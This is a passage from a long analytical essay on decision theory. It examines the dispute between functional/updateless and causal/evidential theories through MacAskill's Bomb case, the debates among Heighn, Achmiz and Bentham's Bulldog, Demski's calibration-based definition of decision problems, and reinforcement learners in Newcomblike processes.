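But UDT agrees with Gallow about the coin. Under the prior, betting only when the oracle foresees heads is worth $50, and always betting is worth $25. The disagreement returns if someone offers the bet before the oracle speaks, and only to people who the oracle correctly expects would accept even after hearing "tails". People who would accept gain $25 on average, and people who would refuse never get the offer. UDT then recommends betting on heads even when the coin is certain to land tails, while Gallow's rule still forbids it. Gallow's original example shows that a known fact can override a chance, but both sides can accept that, because nobody's policy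 affects the offer in that example.

Gallow also tries to explain why people feel drawn to acts that achieve nothing. Suppose a reliable predictor put $100 in each of two boxes if she expected the agent to take the first, and $10 in each if she expected it to take the second. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the first box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste of money whichever amount he saw. Gallow thinks the agent controls what it has reason to believe about the boxes and mistakes this for control over what they contain. He advises people in such cases to imagine the choice from the friend's position. The agent in Bomb is already in that position. A defender of FDT would reply that the friend sees one pair of boxes but not how the predictor decided what to put in them. If she simulated the agent, FDT also recommends the first box.

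Gallow doesn't advise agents to hold fixed everything they know. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and hardly anything else blackens them. An oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. The philosopher Reuben Stern argued about a similar case that the agent might as well smoke, since she already knows what will happen to her lungs. Gallow answers that she doesn't know her lungs will blacken even if she refrains. Refraining would give her evidence that the oracle was wrong, so she shouldn't take its report for granted while deciding.

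The same distinction applies to what the agent in Bomb knows. Given the bomb and the predictor's reliability, it can infer that it will almost certainly take Right. That inference fails if it decides on Left, so it shouldn't regard its choice as settled. But the bomb stays where it is even if the agent decides on Left. A supporter of FDT will say that the bomb also depends on the choice, through the simulation. Gallow counts only causal dependence. His rule makes premise 2 precise, but it doesn't give someone who already accepts dependence through the simulation a reason to reject it.

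### Heighn's two defences

In the 2021 debate, Heighn maintained that Left is the correct decision, yet wrote, "If I ever find myself in the Bomb scenario, I Right-box." Achmiz called this position "straightforwardly contradictory". Heighn explained that choosing Right would be a logical consequence and not really a decision. If there is a bomb, the predictor's model of him has already chosen Right, so he will too. He still considered Left correct because he makes the decision twice, first in the predictor's model, when there is no bomb yet.

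These statements are consistent if the one about taking Right is only a prediction. Suppose a woman is unsure of her own policy and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she would take Right if she saw a bomb. Because people who would take Left almost never see the bomb, once she sees it the odds are about 10¹⁸ to one that she will take Right. She can accept this and still think Left is the better policy, much as a man in a casino can predict that he will gamble and still think he shouldn't.

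But Heighn went further and compared taking Left in front of the bomb to two calculators giving different answers to 2 + 2. The predictor sometimes fails, so an agent can take Left in front of the bomb. Achmiz asked what would happen if a cosmic ray struck the agent's brain as it was about to take Right and made it take Left, in which case the agent would burn. An agent that follows FDT also takes Left in the rare case where it meets the bomb, so Heighn can't both follow the theory and expect to take Right there.

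Heighn also conceded more than he had to. He told Achmiz they agreed that, for someone facing the bomb, "all that matters is the bomb." This comes close to premise 3, and Nesov objected that it is false for a UDT agent. After granting it, Heighn could dispute only whether anyone would be in that situation.

Four years later, he gave a different defence in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025), which begins with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and puts a person to sleep in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. She wakes unable to tell which room she is in and may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if it came up tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it. Heighn says that it makes no sense to ask whether she should take it "if the coin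 came up tails", because she can't tell whether it did. In his view, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what to do in front of the bomb, since the agent may be the simulation.

The woman in Identical Rooms has observed nothing that bears on the coin. Her updated probability of heads is still one half, and Achmiz would take the box too, so the case does not test whether prior chances still count. Heighn's new defence therefore depends on the agent's uncertainty about where it is, and it gives Achmiz no reason to change his mind about an agent that knows it is real. One commenter asked whether FDT requires the agent to suspect that it is a simulation, and another said it doesn't. If the second commenter is right, Heighn defended Left on narrower grounds than FDT provides.

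Heighn also claimed that if Omega predicts by simulation, counterfactual mugging has the same structure as Identical Rooms. But the woman in Identical Rooms keeps the $10,000 herself, so the two cases match only if the simulated agent cares about the money its real counterpart would receive, as it does in Slepnev's game tree.

### Rarity and self-interest, June 2026

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes essentially the same objection as Achmiz, that the agent knows for certain what will happen if it takes Left and that the rarity of the case does not matter.

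A commenter replied by comparing Bomb to a lottery ticket that costs $100 and has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning $1 million. The commenter argued that nobody should buy the ticket, and that it would be silly to object that this particular ticket will win when the buyer doesn't know that. Other readers pointed out that the agent in Bomb knows what is in the box, and that somebody who knew her ticket would win should buy it. The lottery resembles Achmiz's version with closed boxes, where he agreed that Left is reasonable.

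Bentham's Bulldog answered that a theory of rational choice has to give the right advice in every case, however strange. For example, one wrong verdict about what to do would refute utilitarianism, but a case in which being a utilitarian turned out badly would not. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Bomb is too improbable to count as a counterexample. But defenders such as Nesov think Bomb's improbability is part of what makes the advice good, so they don't accept that the verdict is wrong.

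Another commenter illustrated how rare the bomb is with an agent who faces the problem once a second for the whole age of the universe. If the agent always took Left, the chance of ever meeting a bomb would be roughly one in two million. This makes always taking Left look very attractive in advance, but Achmiz could accept that without giving up premise 3.

Defenders of FDT often say that the agent might be the simulation, in which case taking Left helps the real agent. In the post's other argument, Bentham's Bulldog replied that decision theorists usually assume self-interest, and that a self-interested simulation would care about itself and not the person outside.

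A similar point applies to an agent who is certainly real. Before the predictor acts, a self-interested woman knows only that whichever outcome occurs will happen to her, so she would gladly bind herself to Left. Once she sees the bomb, she knows that she will burn if she takes Left, and that the $100 savings would have gone to versions of her that never existed. She still cares about what happens to her, but that now favours Right, and she need not have made an error at either time.

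A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post gave a simple example of this shift. A machine is about to duplicate someone, and one of the copies will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other. Before the duplication, the person wants the chooser to give the other copy two scoops, since she might turn out to be either copy. Afterwards, a chooser who cares only about itself takes the single scoop, which the person would have prevented if she could.

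Defenders of FDT had several answers. One said that he isn't selfish in this way, and that if he were in a simulation, he would still want the version of himself outside to be happy. He added that personal identity is too poorly defined for selfishness to be rational. This may persuade people who share his view of identity, but a selfish person would need different values to accept it.

Another commenter agreed that a purely selfish simulation would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but noted that it would lose nothing by taking one, because the simulation almost certainly ends as soon as it chooses. A little goodwill towards its counterpart would be enough to make it take one box. In Bomb, the simulated agent might have to feel itself burn, so it would need far more goodwill.

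Bentham's Bulldog also claimed to know that he is not a simulation, because he is conscious and one can stipulate that the simulation isn't. The same commenter pointed out that anyone who predicted him by imagining his reasoning would imagine him making the same claim.

The case for Right does not depend on self-interest. Self-interest is one reason an agent may care only about what is actual, but an altruist may also do so. Suppose the bomb would kill a stranger instead of the agent, and the agent cares about everyone equally. If the agent cares only about what is actual, it should still pay the $100, because the stranger exists and nobody benefits from savings that were never made.

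### The price of a policy, July 2026

Two posts in July 2026 tried to make Left seem less strange while accepting that the bomb is there. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats burning to death as a loss the agent accepts in order to have a good policy. On its account, a predictor who acts on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise is in effect another player, whose moves respond to the agent's policy. It compares the agent's loss to those that players often accept in one branch of a game to gain in the others.

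The post's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the players are dividing $10 and the proposer can predict how the responder will act. The proposer offers $4 to someone who would reject any smaller amount, and $1 to someone who would accept anything. Being willing to reject $1 then earns the responder an extra $3. But if the proposer offers $1 by mistake, rejecting it costs the responder $1 and gains nothing.

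This comparison makes Left look less peculiar to FDT, but it doesn't answer Achmiz. In an exchange that MIRI published in 2017, one participant guessed that game theorists would get such problems right once someone had specified them in enough detail. But Selten's requirement is part of game theory, and under it the responder should accept the $1. *Pragmatic FDT* acknowledges that this is an old dispute about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial. In its words, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

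The post also proposes a replacement for FDT. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that are likely to compute the same function as its own decision-making, such as a simulation inside a predictor. For each one, it finds the rule from inputs to outputs that would have the highest expected utility if the other process followed the same rule, allowing for the chance that the two don't actually compute the same function. If the best of these rules beats CDT's recommendation, the agent adopts it. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

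These steps address the connection between the choice and the prediction, but they don't specify whether to calculate expected utility with the probabilities from before or after the agent sees the bomb. Under the prior probabilities, a rule of taking Left has an expected loss near zero, which beats CDT's loss of $100. Under the updated probabilities, the same rule means certain death, so the agent falls back on CDT and takes Right. The post's discussion of Bomb assumes that the prior is the right one to use, which Achmiz rejects.

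The other July post, in which the Right box contains a glitter bomb, drops the claim that taking Left is rational. It proposes the name "commitment theory" for the study of what it would have been good to commit to in advance. It invites readers to make one "great commitment" now, which is to always do whatever they would have wanted to precommit to. The prior still matters on this view, because the earlier self would have used it to choose a commitment. Someone who has made the great commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, even though decision theory recommends Right. The post treats whether anyone could keep such a commitment with her life at stake as an empirical question.

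This concedes most of what the critics wanted. A month earlier, Bentham's Bulldog had granted that something like FDT might describe the dispositions it would be good to have. The post claims one advantage over MacAskill's global expected utility theory. Suppose Omega bases its offer on a digit of pi, and the agent had no disposition covering the case. Once the agent knows the digit, a theory that updates gives no weight to the other possibility, even when evaluating dispositions. An agent that has made the great commitment can still work out what it would have been good to commit to.

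The proposal has a timing problem, because a commitment can causally influence only the predictions made after it. According to the post, this is a minor problem for humans, since nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough for it to matter. But the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If the agent made the great commitment after the predictor ran her prediction, a causal decision theorist will see no benefit in applying it to Bomb, even when judging from the moment the agent made it.

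In the post's story, the agent takes Left out of loyalty to a commitment. He reaches for the Right box, stops, and reflects that he could never live with betraying himself. The stated chance explains why he made the commitment, but it isn't what he acts on at the boxes. If he would rather burn than break the commitment, Left gives him the outcome he prefers, and he should take it even under Guaranteed Payoffs.

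The post's author doubts that this framing can ultimately succeed, because a full defence of Left as the correct choice has to take a position on metaphysics. One such position denies premise 2. If every possible outcome exists somewhere, the outcomes with an empty Left box do occur, and an agent whose choice is linked with the predictions made in those outcomes can take Left to benefit people who exist. In 2021, Heighn had denied making any such assumption and said he was talking only about possible worlds, and Achmiz had asked why those should matter if they aren't actual. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a later post from 2026, Wei Dai noted that his original proposal for UDT had been explicit about its metaphysical assumptions. An agent who believes that the other outcomes exist can answer Achmiz's question, but MacAskill's description of Bomb gives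 the agent no reason to believe this.

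## Decision problems defined by how they place an agent, 2026

In his 2019 reply to MacAskill, Demski asked for a procedure that puts agents into a decision problem, and he admitted he had made the point hastily. In *Coherent Care*, published around the start of March 2026, he made that procedure part of the definition of a decision problem. Some of his friends still did not see the appeal of UDT. He wanted an argument that would count against CDT and EDT in their usual forms but leave room for other theories that update.

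Demski describes three things decision theory might be: a theory of good advice for people facing choices, a theory of how to design procedures that choose well, or an account of agency as something we find in nature. He compares these to Cole Wyeth's division of the subject into theories of actions, policies and agents, though Wyeth would make them separate fields. If they are separate, CDT can be right about the act in Bomb and UDT right about the policy, so the two don't conflict. MacAskill's global expected utility theory reconciles them in a similar way. Demski thinks that reconciling them like this is giving up too easily.

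### Advice to someone at a decision-point

An adviser needs to know what a person believes and values, and what that person can do. Demski calls the beliefs and values a subjective state, and he calls that state plus the available actions a decision-point. EDT needs only probabilities and utilities in the state, while CDT also needs causal information. Demski thinks people who see decision theory as advice typically treat a decision-point as the whole decision problem.

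Seen this way, Bomb requires only an agent who is certain that there is a bomb in Left, prefers losing $100 to burning to death, and can take either box. The agent may also remember the predictor's failure rate, but CDT and EDT don't use that rate once the agent is certain about the bomb.

Demski's first example is transparent Newcomb, in which Omega fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. As a commenter pointed out, Demski says in the set-up that the agent sees a full large box, but his analysis discusses an empty one.

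The best policy depends on whether Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box or an empty one. If the prediction concerns a full box, the agent should leave the $1,000 when the large box is full and take it when the large box is empty. If the prediction concerns an empty box, the agent should do the reverse. With a perfect predictor, the agent then always finds the large box full and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. Demski mentions several such variants in a footnote and thinks the differences matter little on most theories. That is fair for his purposes, because in both versions UDT gives up $1,000 in the situation the prediction concerns, and CDT and EDT do not. The examples below use the full-box version.

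### The smoking lesion in numbers

Demski's second example is the smoking lesion. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies in the 1950s suggested that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking.

Suppose 200 people in a population of 1,000 carry the lesion. Of the carriers, 90% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of the other 800, 10% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking itself does no harm.

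| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 carriers | 180 | 162 | 20 | 18 |
| 800 others | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Everyone | 260 | 166 (64%) | 740 | 54 (7%) |

The textbook chapter assigns a value of 1 to smoking and −10 to cancer. An EDT agent that relies on the last row expects about −5.4 from smoking and −0.7 from abstaining, so it abstains. A CDT agent treats its chance of having the lesion as the same whether or not it smokes. If it uses the overall cancer rate of 22%, it expects −1.2 from smoking and −2.2 from abstaining, so it smokes.

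If all 1,000 people follow a procedure that always smokes, 220 of them get cancer, so the rate among smokers is 22%, not the stated 64%. Demski argues that a CDT agent who knows how it chooses must either reject the statistics or deny that they apply to it. EDT agents have the same problem, because if everyone abstains, the rate among non-smokers is 22% instead of 7%.

Nothing in the decision point reveals the error, because a person can believe both the 64% and the 7% without violating any axiom of probability. Demski had set the smoking lesion aside for years because it seemed ill-defined, but transparent Newcomb seemed fine to him, even though some agents can't get into that situation either. To explain the difference, he needed to define what it means to put an agent into a problem.

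### A problem as a function

Demski defines a decision procedure as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action, possibly at random. A decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a record of what happened, together with a utility. The problem may involve chance and may query the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't read the procedure's source code. In 2019, Demski told Leong that a decision theorist works with a "world with a hole in it", where an agent fills the hole.

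The earlier construction for Bomb becomes a function of this kind if it queries the procedure twice. The first query, at a decision-point where the agent sees a bomb in Left, supplies the prediction. The second is at a decision-point that matches what the boxes then contain. Writing the first query requires deciding what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill's description doesn't specify. The function also gives a result for every procedure, including one that takes Left only when it contains a bomb.

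The smoking lesion problem is harder to write as a function. The function can give one person in five the lesion, query the procedure, and then decide who gets cancer. But it has no step that could set the smoking rates to 90% and 10%, because the procedure determines who smokes. The lesion could affect smoking only if it changed the decision-point or overrode the procedure's answer.

The ban on reading source code captures much of what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by a fair problem. A function that obeys it can penalize an agent for what it would do, but not for following CDT. It can still reward any agent that picks the alphabetically first option, so some rigged problems remain. The ban also limits what a predictor can be. If she relies on a trait that merely accompanies one-boxing, as Wells supposed, her forecast doesn't come from querying the agent's procedure and wouldn't change if that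 procedure were replaced. Someone who thinks real predictors work this way will say that Demski's definition assumes the link between choice and prediction that causal decision theorists deny.

### Observation calibration

Demski thinks it unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame it for a wrong answer. He adds that readers need not agree about the unfairness, as long as they accept a meaningful difference between misdescribed problems and accurately described ones. He gives two ways to define the difference.

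The first is observation calibration. To test a problem for a given procedure:

1. Run the problem with that procedure many times to find the true probability P of each possible world.
2. Match each query with an observation event O, such as "the large box is full". The procedure answers from O alone and remembers no earlier queries.
3. Among the worlds where O is true, find the probability of every other proposition X, written P(X | O).
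4. Check that the beliefs supplied with the query equal these probabilities, and that its estimates of utility are accurate in the same way. If O has probability zero, there is nothing to check.

The technical name for the setting in step 2 is a memoryless POMDP, short for partially observable Markov decision process.

Suppose 100,000 agents who would take both boxes play transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor. About 1,000 of them find the large box full, and they are right to be certain that it is. The predictor has also queried the procedure at that same decision-point in the other 99,000 runs, where the box is empty. These queries do not affect the calibration, because step 3 counts only worlds where the box is full, so the problem passes. The smoking lesion fails if everyone smokes, because the agents believe that 64% of smokers get cancer, when the true figure is 22%.

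Observation calibration favours UDT because it allows problems in which an agent is queried about a situation that may not occur, is certain that it is in that situation, and gives an answer that affects payoffs elsewhere. An agent that updates ignores those other payoffs. Bomb also meets this condition, because wherever there is a bomb in Left, the agent is right to be certain of it. If one then scores procedures by their average result, UDT picks the best procedure in each such problem, which in Bomb is the one that takes Left.

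EDT can't calculate an expected value conditional on an act with probability zero, and an agent that knows how it will choose gives probability zero to every other act. One of three remedies Demski considers is to have EDT never choose an act with probability zero. But suppose a problem supplies an agent with the belief that it will certainly take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill. The agent then takes the $5, which makes the belief true. A problem could force EDT into any act this way. Demski regards this as a real defect and compares it to a learner whose unlucky prior makes it avoid something it has hardly ever tried.

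Another remedy is to assume that the agent's hand trembles, so that it occasionally takes each option it has rejected. It would then sometimes take the $10 and learn that doing so is better. The remaining remedy is to exempt the agent's beliefs about its own acts from calibration and require only that its beliefs about what follows from each act be accurate.

### Subjective-state calibration

The second definition treats the agent's entire subjective state as its observation. Each run of the problem produces a list of the states at which the function queried the procedure. The agent's beliefs in each state must match the frequencies of worlds across all the runs in which that state occurs. If the agent assigns a 30% chance to rain in some state, it must rain in 30% of the runs where that state occurs.

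Queries made only for a prediction now count as occurrences of the agent's state. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor queries the agent in the state of being certain that the large box is full, so this state occurs in every run. The table shows how often the box is actually full when the predictor is 99% accurate.

| What the agent would do on seeing a full box | Agent's belief that the box is full | True rate, by observation | True rate, by subjective state |
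|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Take both | 100% | 100% | 1% |

To repair the problem, Demski replaces the certainty with a state in which the agent sees what appears to be a full box and knows that it may be imaginary. Omega is still allowed to imagine agents, but not to fool them about this.

After the repair, an agent can update and still take one box. Suppose it normally one-boxes. In 100,000 runs, it has 100,000 imaginary sightings of a full box and 99,000 real ones, so each sighting has about an even chance of being imaginary. If the sighting is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If it is imaginary, taking both cuts the chance of a full box from 99% to 1%, which costs the agent's real counterpart about $979,000 on average. An agent that follows CDT and cares about its counterpart's winnings will therefore take one box. An agent that normally takes both has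 even more reason to switch, since about 99% of its sightings are imaginary. In Bomb, by contrast, such an agent could settle on either box.

Subjective-state calibration thus favours theories that tell agents to update, because it gives agents the information they need to choose well by updating. It also rules out MacAskill's stipulation of certainty for an agent who would take Left, since nearly every bomb such an agent sees is simulated. MacAskill's supporters can reply that a predictor who works out what someone would do does not create another person looking at a bomb. There is no such distinction in Demski's functions, because any forecast that depends on the procedure has to come from a query.

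Under this definition, imagining an agent can also change how confident the agent should be, even if the imagining has no other effect. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a transparent box holds $10 or nothing. An agent who sees $10 is right to be certain of it. Now suppose a bystander imagines, in every run, how the agent would react to seeing $10, but does nothing with the answer. The state of being certain that there is $10 now occurs in every run, but the money is there in only half of them, so the agent's confidence has to change even though the stakes are the same. Observation calibration is unaffected. Demski also dislikes having to include a rule for counting an agent's real and imagined instances, a disputed question like the one raised by the absent-minded driver problem.

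Demski thinks observation calibration is probably more general than subjective-state calibration. A technique called superconditioning can represent almost any change of belief as ordinary conditionalization in a larger space of possibilities, as long as no probability rises from zero. This turns essentially every problem calibrated by subjective state into one calibrated by observation. The reverse conversion seems to require weakening the predictors. But he says he could come to believe that the two are equally general.

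He argues for UDT from two premises: that observation calibration is better because it is more general, and that we should judge procedures by their average result over a whole problem. Given both, he says, we can no longer reconcile the theories by saying that they answer different questions. The definitions support only the first premise. Achmiz could agree that Bomb is a well-formed function and that taking Left has the better average, but still deny that the average gives him a reason to take Left and burn.

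### The prior a problem does not supply

Demski's framework also shows a weakness in UDT. For any problem calibrated by observation, UDT identifies a best procedure. But no single procedure is best for all such problems, because a decision-point contains the agent's probabilities after the observation and not the prior.

In counterfactual mugging, if the coin has a chance h of landing heads, a policy of paying on tails is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars on average. That is a gain of $4,950 with a fair coin and a loss of $49.50 with a coin that lands heads once in 200 tosses. An agent who has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero in both cases. If its beliefs cover only how the coin landed and what Omega wants, the two decision-points are identical. A decision procedure must then give the same answer in both, although the agent should pay with the fair coin and refuse with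 the biased one.

The agent might also remember how the coin was weighted, and then the decision-points would differ. Updating preserves that memory, but the agent would still need a rule for turning it into a prior and a reason to keep using that prior after the toss.

Demski calls this "a real cost of UDT". CDT and EDT meet a higher standard in one respect, since EDT needs only the decision-point and CDT also needs only causal information. The drawback is minor if one already thinks of agents as having a prior, as Bayesian models often do. It is more serious if the agent's basic concepts change over time, because its original prior may not cover possibilities it now considers. Demski wants to handle such cases to study trust between humans and AI systems. As one option, he suggests storing the prior in the subjective state alongside the updated beliefs, which would be a form of the open-minded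 updatelessness discussed earlier.

### Lewis and the partly rational agent

The tickle defence of EDT is an older idea related to calibration. Suppose the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, which 90% of carriers and 10% of others feel, and suppose everyone acts on it. The population then has exactly the stated cancer rates of 64% for smokers and 7% for non-smokers. But a woman who feels the desire already has a 64% chance of cancer, and whether she smokes is no further evidence about it. Under EDT, the expected utility is −5.4 for smoking and −6.4 for abstaining, so she should smoke. Her situation is calibrated as long as her beliefs take account of the desire.

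Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the defence to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always gives her something like a tickle. If a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, then once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. Brian Skyrms showed that even under Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, this does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger drops one assumption that Eells and Jeffrey share and finds plausible models in which the two theories agree. Conflicts remain only when a decision-maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

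In his 1981 paper on causal decision theory, Lewis accepted that the tickle defence shows that Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he did not think decision theory should be limited to such agents, and wrote that we may also ask "what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent". He still wanted the agent's beliefs to be coherent, and relaxed only the demand that she know herself. Demski takes Lewis to be treating decision theory as advice, and replies that a designer does not introduce flaws on purpose.

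This is a good reply from someone designing an agent, but people who want advice did not design themselves. Suppose a woman can't tell how strongly she wants to smoke and believes the 64% and 7% apply to her, when her real chance of cancer is 22% whatever she does. CDT correctly tells her to smoke, while EDT tells her to give up something she enjoys for no benefit. An adviser has reason to care that CDT gives the right advice despite her mistake. We shouldn't rest much on one example, though, since other false beliefs could mislead CDT, and Lewis's question does not specify which mistakes to test.

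Demski agrees that calibration is not always realistic. Agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that they become calibrated. He would drop the calibration requirement only if a theory of when agents learn replaced it. He expects even an agent that can't inspect its own beliefs and preferences to learn over time how it tends to behave, and he thinks that is enough for the tickle defence.

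### Agents that learn from results

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, had already studied learners in problems of this sort. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the chances of each next state and reward depend on the present state and the agent's action. In the Newcomblike decision process that the paper defines, they also depend on the agent's policy. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car. Careful driving looks good when one experimental car does it on random days, because other drivers don't know which days those are. Once such cars are common and everyone knows they are careful, people cut in front of them and the journeys take longer.

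Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem as a process with a single state. Let p be the probability with which the policy takes one box. One-boxing then pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, for an average of 10p. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5, for an average of 10p + 5, which is 5 more than one-boxing whatever p is. But the policy's overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10.

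The learners in the paper keep a running estimate of each action's reward and come to choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if the estimates become accurate, such a learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. They call these policies strongly ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that mostly takes one box and occasionally tries both will find that two-boxing yields 15 instead of 10. It shifts towards two-boxing, and if it settles, it ends up getting 5.

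The same thing happens if the learner plays counterfactual mugging repeatedly. On tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, while the reward on heads depends on the learner's policy and not on what it does after heads. A learner whose behavior settles in this game therefore refuses on tails and averages $0 per round, although always paying would average $4,950. It does poorly because it attaches values to acts instead of policies, even though its estimates for each act are accurate. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier studies, learners that attached values directly to policies usually came to choose the best of those they considered.

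Valuing acts does not always do worse. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Always going to the same city earns 0, while choosing between the two with equal chances earns 5 on average. That is the best policy and also the only strongly ratifiable one. Some learners can't settle on it because they nearly always take the action with the highest estimate, so they never mix evenly. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations of this version, a learner that chose more randomly at first reliably found the best policy if it reduced the randomness slowly enough.

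These processes resemble Demski's functions in that the outcome can depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. But they don't give the agent beliefs, so there is nothing to calibrate in advance, and the agent has to learn how the process works from its rewards. Bell and colleagues suggested adding partial observation and imperfect memory as a next step and mentioned memoryless POMDPs, the setting Demski uses for calibration.

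### When failing to fit counts against an agent

According to Demski, criticizing a procedure requires a decision problem that is calibrated for that procedure, and comparing two procedures requires one that is calibrated for both. He was tempted to require calibration for every procedure but decided that this was too strict.

Demski thinks it is usually a good sign when a procedure doesn't fit a problem, because a mistake that can never occur is no reason to fault the procedure. This is Soares's 2017 idea that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. But Demski says a poor fit will sometimes reflect badly on the procedure, and one version of his post notes that Soares was writing only about bad outcomes.

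Without an exception for beliefs about the agent's own acts, an agent could escape criticism too easily. Suppose a problem includes the belief that the agent will certainly take a $10 bill and leave a $5 bill, but a perverse agent takes the $5 instead. Because the belief was false, the problem is miscalibrated for that agent, and on a strict reading nobody can fault its choice. Exempting such beliefs, as one of the remedies for EDT does, solves this case. The agent then fits the problem and can be faulted for giving up $5.

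Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor needs no such exemption. We can't criticize what a two-boxer does on seeing a full box, but the function still returns far less for a two-boxer than for a one-boxer. The smoking lesion doesn't allow a fair comparison until someone corrects its statistics. If everyone has a 22% chance of cancer whatever they do, a CDT agent smokes, and so does an EDT agent whose hand trembles equally often whether or not it carries the lesion. Demski gives no general rule for deciding when a poor fit is the agent's fault. Leong complained about the same gap in 2019.

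### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski's remaining argument against separating acts from policies, which he considers the most important, starts from agents found in nature. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An animal's parts mostly serve common purposes instead of working against one another. He thinks an agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, so good advice should not set one decision against another.

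Under one test he suggests, a procedure fails if switching to another would be better from the standpoint of at least one of the decision-points that the problem queries and worse from the standpoint of none. Economists call such a switch a Pareto improvement. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, Omega makes its offer whether the coin lands heads or tails. Always refusing fails the test because always paying does better in both cases.

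In Nesov's original version, paying gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. If each side cares only about its own outcome, neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other, and an agent may refuse without failing the test. The verdict on Bomb depends on the disputed question of whether an agent that finds Left empty takes this as given. If it does, it loses nothing when the policy for seeing a bomb changes to Right, so the change is a Pareto improvement and taking Left fails. But if the agent thinks Left is empty only because it would have taken Left on seeing a bomb, it has something to lose from the change, and taking Left passes.

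In any case, avoiding conflict does not require UDT. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes an updateless agent from a resolute one, which updates its beliefs but carries out a plan it made earlier. A resolute agent that planned to pay Omega accepts that the coin landed tails and still pays. The same post discusses the philosopher Brian Weatherson's principle that, in a problem with only one real choice, whatever is rational to plan for a situation must also be rational to do on reaching it. Weatherson uses this to argue for a form of causal decision theory. Demski and Weatherson both want planning and acting to agree, but Demski would have the agent act on the best policy, while a causal theorist can have it plan to take the best act.

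Demski allows for both. Using an idea called Geometric UDT, he suggests that an agent may be uncertain about what to care about, and that it should bring the same uncertainty to all its decisions, even when its beliefs differ from one to another. An agent without this uncertainty follows ordinary UDT, while one that treats every fact about the world as bearing on what it should care about updates completely. An agent that cares only about the real world can treat the result of Omega's coin flip as one of those facts, and may then refuse to pay. Demski says he has not fully worked this out. If it succeeds, someone like Achmiz could take Right in Bomb without his decisions conflicting, provided he regards the bomb's presence as bearing on which outcomes matter.
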